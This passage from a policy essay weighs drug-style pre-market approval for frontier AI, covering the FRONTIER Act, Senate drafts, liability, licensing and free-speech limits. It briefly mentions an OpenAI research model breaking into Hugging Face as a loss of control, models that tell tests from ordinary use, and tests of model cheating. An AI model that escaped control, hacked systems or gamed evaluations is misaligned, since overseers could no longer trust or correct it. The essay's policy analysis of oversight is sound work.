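Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, which use so much computing power that data centre owners can probably detect them. But altering an existing model can cost little, and a regulator might never learn that someone has done it. The regulator would also struggle to combine reports of failures. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same drug, whereas two businesses may connect the same model to different tools and get different failures. The business that deploys a model may control the monitoring but know little about how the developer built the model.

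Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, because it stays on the shelf. But thieves could steal a rejected AI model and use it, so an approval law might have to cover training, or the data centres that store the weights, as well as release.

They consider the most serious obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing strict rules on testing and development and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't conclude that approval is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that governments could start with registration and reporting and learn from the results. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while governments are still learning. Since they wrote in 2024, tests of hacking ability have improved a great deal, but heavy internal use of unreleased models has made enforcement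 harder.

### Where to put the gates

*Certified Safe* adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. The developer gets permission before a large training run.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements that the model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator verifies them and checks the results against the list.
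4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets the legal conditions of release, with instructions for keeping the model safe and secure afterwards.

For example, one requirement could be that the public version doesn't help novices make a nerve agent. The developer might test this with a trial with novices and a team of paid attackers. If the model passed only with its safeguards in place, the card could allow the developer to host it but not publish its weights. The regulator could stop the project before training or before release.

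*Certified Safe* supports copying the FAA by citing its record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to rely on developers' employees in the same way.

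The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA. The institute emphasises that developers must justify their product at several stages before it reaches the market, and that riskier and more novel products undergo more tests. Applied to AI, this would mean less scrutiny for a minor update than for a new kind of model. The institute also credits the FDA's legal power to demand trial results and patient data with helping to reduce risk.

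The AI Now Institute doubts that pre-market approval suits general-purpose models. Its report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, because a regulator can test whether a product does a particular job safely and well. Nobody can list every possible harm from the underlying model in advance, and the methods regulators use for risks to the whole financial system may suit it better. The institute would at least require developers to document their models so that others can evaluate the applications built on them.

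AI Now also wants evidence that AI products work, since most policy addresses only their dangers. If an employer screens job applicants with a program that picks no better than chance, the applicants are harmed by a product they did not choose. An efficacy requirement could remove many such products. It would not have stopped OpenAI's research model from breaking into Hugging Face, because that model never became an application. Preventing that kind of danger requires an approval step earlier in development.

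### What the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed of the American bills on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, with revenue and spending measured over three years:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
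|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

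A new official at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

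This is a strong emergency power, and covering internal use fills an important gap. But the developer could release a model without permission, and the secretary would have to justify an order at any hearing, so the burden of proof would stay with the government, as it did under the 1906 food and drug law. A catastrophic risk also has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if its research model was above the compute threshold, because a loss of control counts as an incident even when nobody is hurt. But the secretary would have needed evidence of a much larger danger to halt the tests.

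The thresholds in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) have two weaknesses. As under California's SB 53, a well-funded company with no sales would escape the heaviest duties. The Commerce Department could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below 10^26 operations. The bill would not cover those models, and only Congress could extend it to them.

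The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the FDA's test for drugs, but it sets no maximum risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and it has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. At $13 million a life, close to the value American agencies use in cost-benefit studies, the expected loss is:

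0.1 × 10,000 × $13 million = $13 billion

The benefits are larger, so the safeguards could count as acceptable. A sensible verifier would probably object, but a legislature that wanted to rule out such a gamble would have to add a separate limit.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action in September. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

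### Other proposals in Washington and London

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One House bill, a direct response to the Hugging Face break-in, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That power resembles the FDA's power to withdraw a drug more than its power to refuse to approve one.

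In September, senators were negotiating something closer to approval, and were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking those steps. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Developers would have to supply the evidence, as drug companies do, but only when the secretary asked. A separate Democratic bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, compared with up to 30 days under Trump's voluntary scheme.

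The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A developer could not get a banned system approved by supplying better evidence. In *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the magazine Reason (2026) reports that Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

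*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 policy paper, borrows from the rules for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Under its proposal, government agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check those safeguards while the companies built their models. But a developer may not know a model's hazard level until after training, whereas a laboratory usually knows which germ it is about to handle.

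| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence and reviewer | What the government could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Compute, then revenue and spending | Company reports, auditors and licensed verifiers | Development, release or internal use, if catastrophe is imminent | Referred to House committees, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch bill | A risky model | Government judgement | Continued operation of the model | Unveiled July 2026 |
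| Senate draft | Duty of care for AI developers | Proof of reasonable steps, for the commerce secretary | Unsafe models | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | No evidence would earn an exemption | Advanced development itself | Introduced September 2026 |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard level | Embedded federal examiners | Untested AI in high-risk military and intelligence work | Policy paper, November 2026 |

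The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

Supporters of regulation disagree about who should write the standards. The FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks but leave each company to identify its own risk thresholds. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of groups including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies ask for government-set standards and compulsory independent evaluation before both internal and public deployment. The coalition also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties in several of the areas it covers, and the Senate draft would also override state laws.

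Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI on 7 October, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that they include a federal role in testing. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replies that a federal law must replace the states' rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. One national standard would be simpler, but if it were weak, no state could make up for it with stricter rules of its own.

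Britain's Parliament is having a similar debate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies gaps in British regulation, including legal access to models, safety evidence before release, controls on internal use and a power to stop.

### Political misuse and capture by large companies

A government that can refuse a licence can punish a company it dislikes. Supporters can reply that American developers already faced this danger in 2026 without an approval law, when officials shut down Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6. A statute could set public criteria, require officials to explain their decisions and let judges review those decisions.

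The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another shutdown like June's harder to justify, although officials could cite another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. The commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would still make the final decision. If a separate scientific body had to publish its opinion first, as EFSA does, the public could at least see when a politician overruled it.

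A second complaint is that large companies can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups and university laboratories can't. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a follow-up to a 2023 article by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, argues that "paperwork favors the powerful". Some of the largest companies do support regulation. Microsoft lobbied for licensing in 2023, and its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

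A high capability threshold would largely answer the complaint about start-ups, since few of them train frontier models, but it would not stop large companies from influencing the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own verifier, and a verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry, and by revoking their licences if models they verified prove to lack acceptable safeguards. Having the regulator assign the verifiers would be safer, much as the EMA's committee chooses who leads each assessment.

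### China and open weights

One objection to approval laws is that Chinese developers could catch up while American ones wait for approval. Supporters can reply that the law would apply to foreign models too, as a Swiss drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell in the United States. Chinese developers would then gain no advantage in the American market, though they could gain one elsewhere. The government could also let its own defenders use a model during the review.

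Carpenter and Ezell think common international standards matter far more for AI than for medicines, because harm from an AI model can spread across borders and companies may move to countries with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation gives some reason to hope that countries will adopt stricter rules, since European countries once had weaker drug rules than the United States and moved towards the American standard. But that took decades, and a lead in AI may last only months, so international competition is a strong objection to slow reviews and a much weaker one to a review of a few weeks.

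Open-weight models make the problem worse, because border inspections cannot keep out a file that people can download. A country can still control what its own developers publish. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, even if the developer has already released the model in another form. The House of Commons committee likewise wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. These measures would protect people from domestic mistakes but would have little effect on foreign models. For those, governments would have to strengthen their defences or negotiate.

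### Would a licence violate free speech?

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an official order that stops speech before publication, is unconstitutional. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-style licence for software that generates speech sounds like one. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) gives this view some support. In that case, a federal appeals panel ruled that export licences for encryption code were an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2025, however, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

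A regulator could more easily defend its tests against a free-speech challenge if they measured what a model can do and ignored the opinions in its output. Breaking into a computer network is not speech, even if an AI agent does it by writing code. Instructions for making a weapon are harder to classify. A test like China's, which checks a chatbot's political answers, would almost certainly be unlawful in the United States.

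In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go to court to keep a film off the screen. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and burden of proof fit that ruling fairly well, although the developer, rather than the government, would have to start the court case. A law that kept every frontier model off the market until its developer proved it safe would fit the ruling badly if judges treated models as speech. AI Now suggests that requiring approval to sell a product may be legally safer than requiring approval to market it, as the FDA does.

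### Standards before the science is ready

A regulator can't fairly require developers to prove that a model is safe if nobody agrees on what "safe" means. Tests also miss some of a model's abilities, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. These problems are probably the best argument against a general licence for frontier models.

Crude AI tests don't rule out a narrower approval law. Toxicology was crude in 1938, but a few animal tests would still have shown that Massengill's elixir was poisonous. Requiring companies to supply evidence then helped the science improve, which AI Now considers one of the FDA's most useful lessons. A legislature could begin by requiring approval for models with dangerous hacking abilities, which evaluators can measure fairly well, and require only reports on dangers such as deception. It could extend the approval requirement to other dangers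 as the tests improved. A model might pass the hacking test and still be dangerous in some other way, so the certificate would have to name the dangers that the regulator had checked.

### Approval as an endorsement

People who fear AI most may also object to approval. If nobody can show that a very capable model is safe, an official certificate would make it look safer than it is. Customers might stop asking questions, and the developer might gain legal protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device blocked many injury claims under state law. An AI licence with the same effect could leave victims worse off than no licence would.

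A regulator can keep a product off the market when evidence is missing, but it can also come under pressure to approve it. The FDA approved aducanumab against its advisers' judgement, under pressure from patients with few other treatments. An AI regulator would face developers with billions at stake and a government worried about China. Congress could reduce the harm from a bad decision by stating that approval does not protect a developer from lawsuits, but it can't guarantee that officials will refuse a popular model.

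### Liability with insurance

Governments could make developers pay for the harm their models cause instead of checking the models in advance. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Relying on liability would avoid delays and let companies find the cheapest precautions. Liability suits common, traceable harms better than a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

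Compulsory insurance would help with that weakness, because the insurer would pay when the developer couldn't, and would have a reason to inspect the developer before covering it. American nuclear operators have to carry insurance, and they also have to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the policy covers. They still need a government licence, so in that industry insurance supplements approval.

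An insurer has to know roughly how likely a loss is. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected annual loss is $10 million, and a safeguard that halves the chance could save the developer about $5 million a year in premiums. But if experts' estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss could be from $1 million to $100 million a year. Insurers might then refuse cover, or charge so much that requiring insurance would work like a ban.

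### Licensing the developer, or inspecting it all the time

A government could also license the company and let it decide when to release each model, much as a bank doesn't need approval for every loan. The licence could require secure storage for weights, isolated test environments and a working system for reporting incidents. It would cover internal use without delaying every new version. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a regulator could have barred OpenAI from running further cybersecurity tests until it had switched on its monitoring software.

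One objection to licensing companies is that a good company can still make a bad model. In Gray Swan's tests of cheating, Google had both the worst model and one that did fairly well. Another objection is that revoking the licence of a company that millions of people rely on would be so disruptive that officials might never do it. They would need milder penalties, such as limits on particular tests or models.

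Continuous inspection could work with either kind of licence. The United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to figures Carpenter and Ezell cite, and regulators collect hundreds of indicators from banks every quarter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies outside assessment to AI companies' safety and security practices as a whole. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can check.

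Inspectors inside a company could notice a dangerous experiment before it became a product, which a review at release can't do. But they could grow too friendly with the people they inspect, or find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. AI inspectors would therefore need the power to halt a training run or a release when a developer ignored a serious warning.
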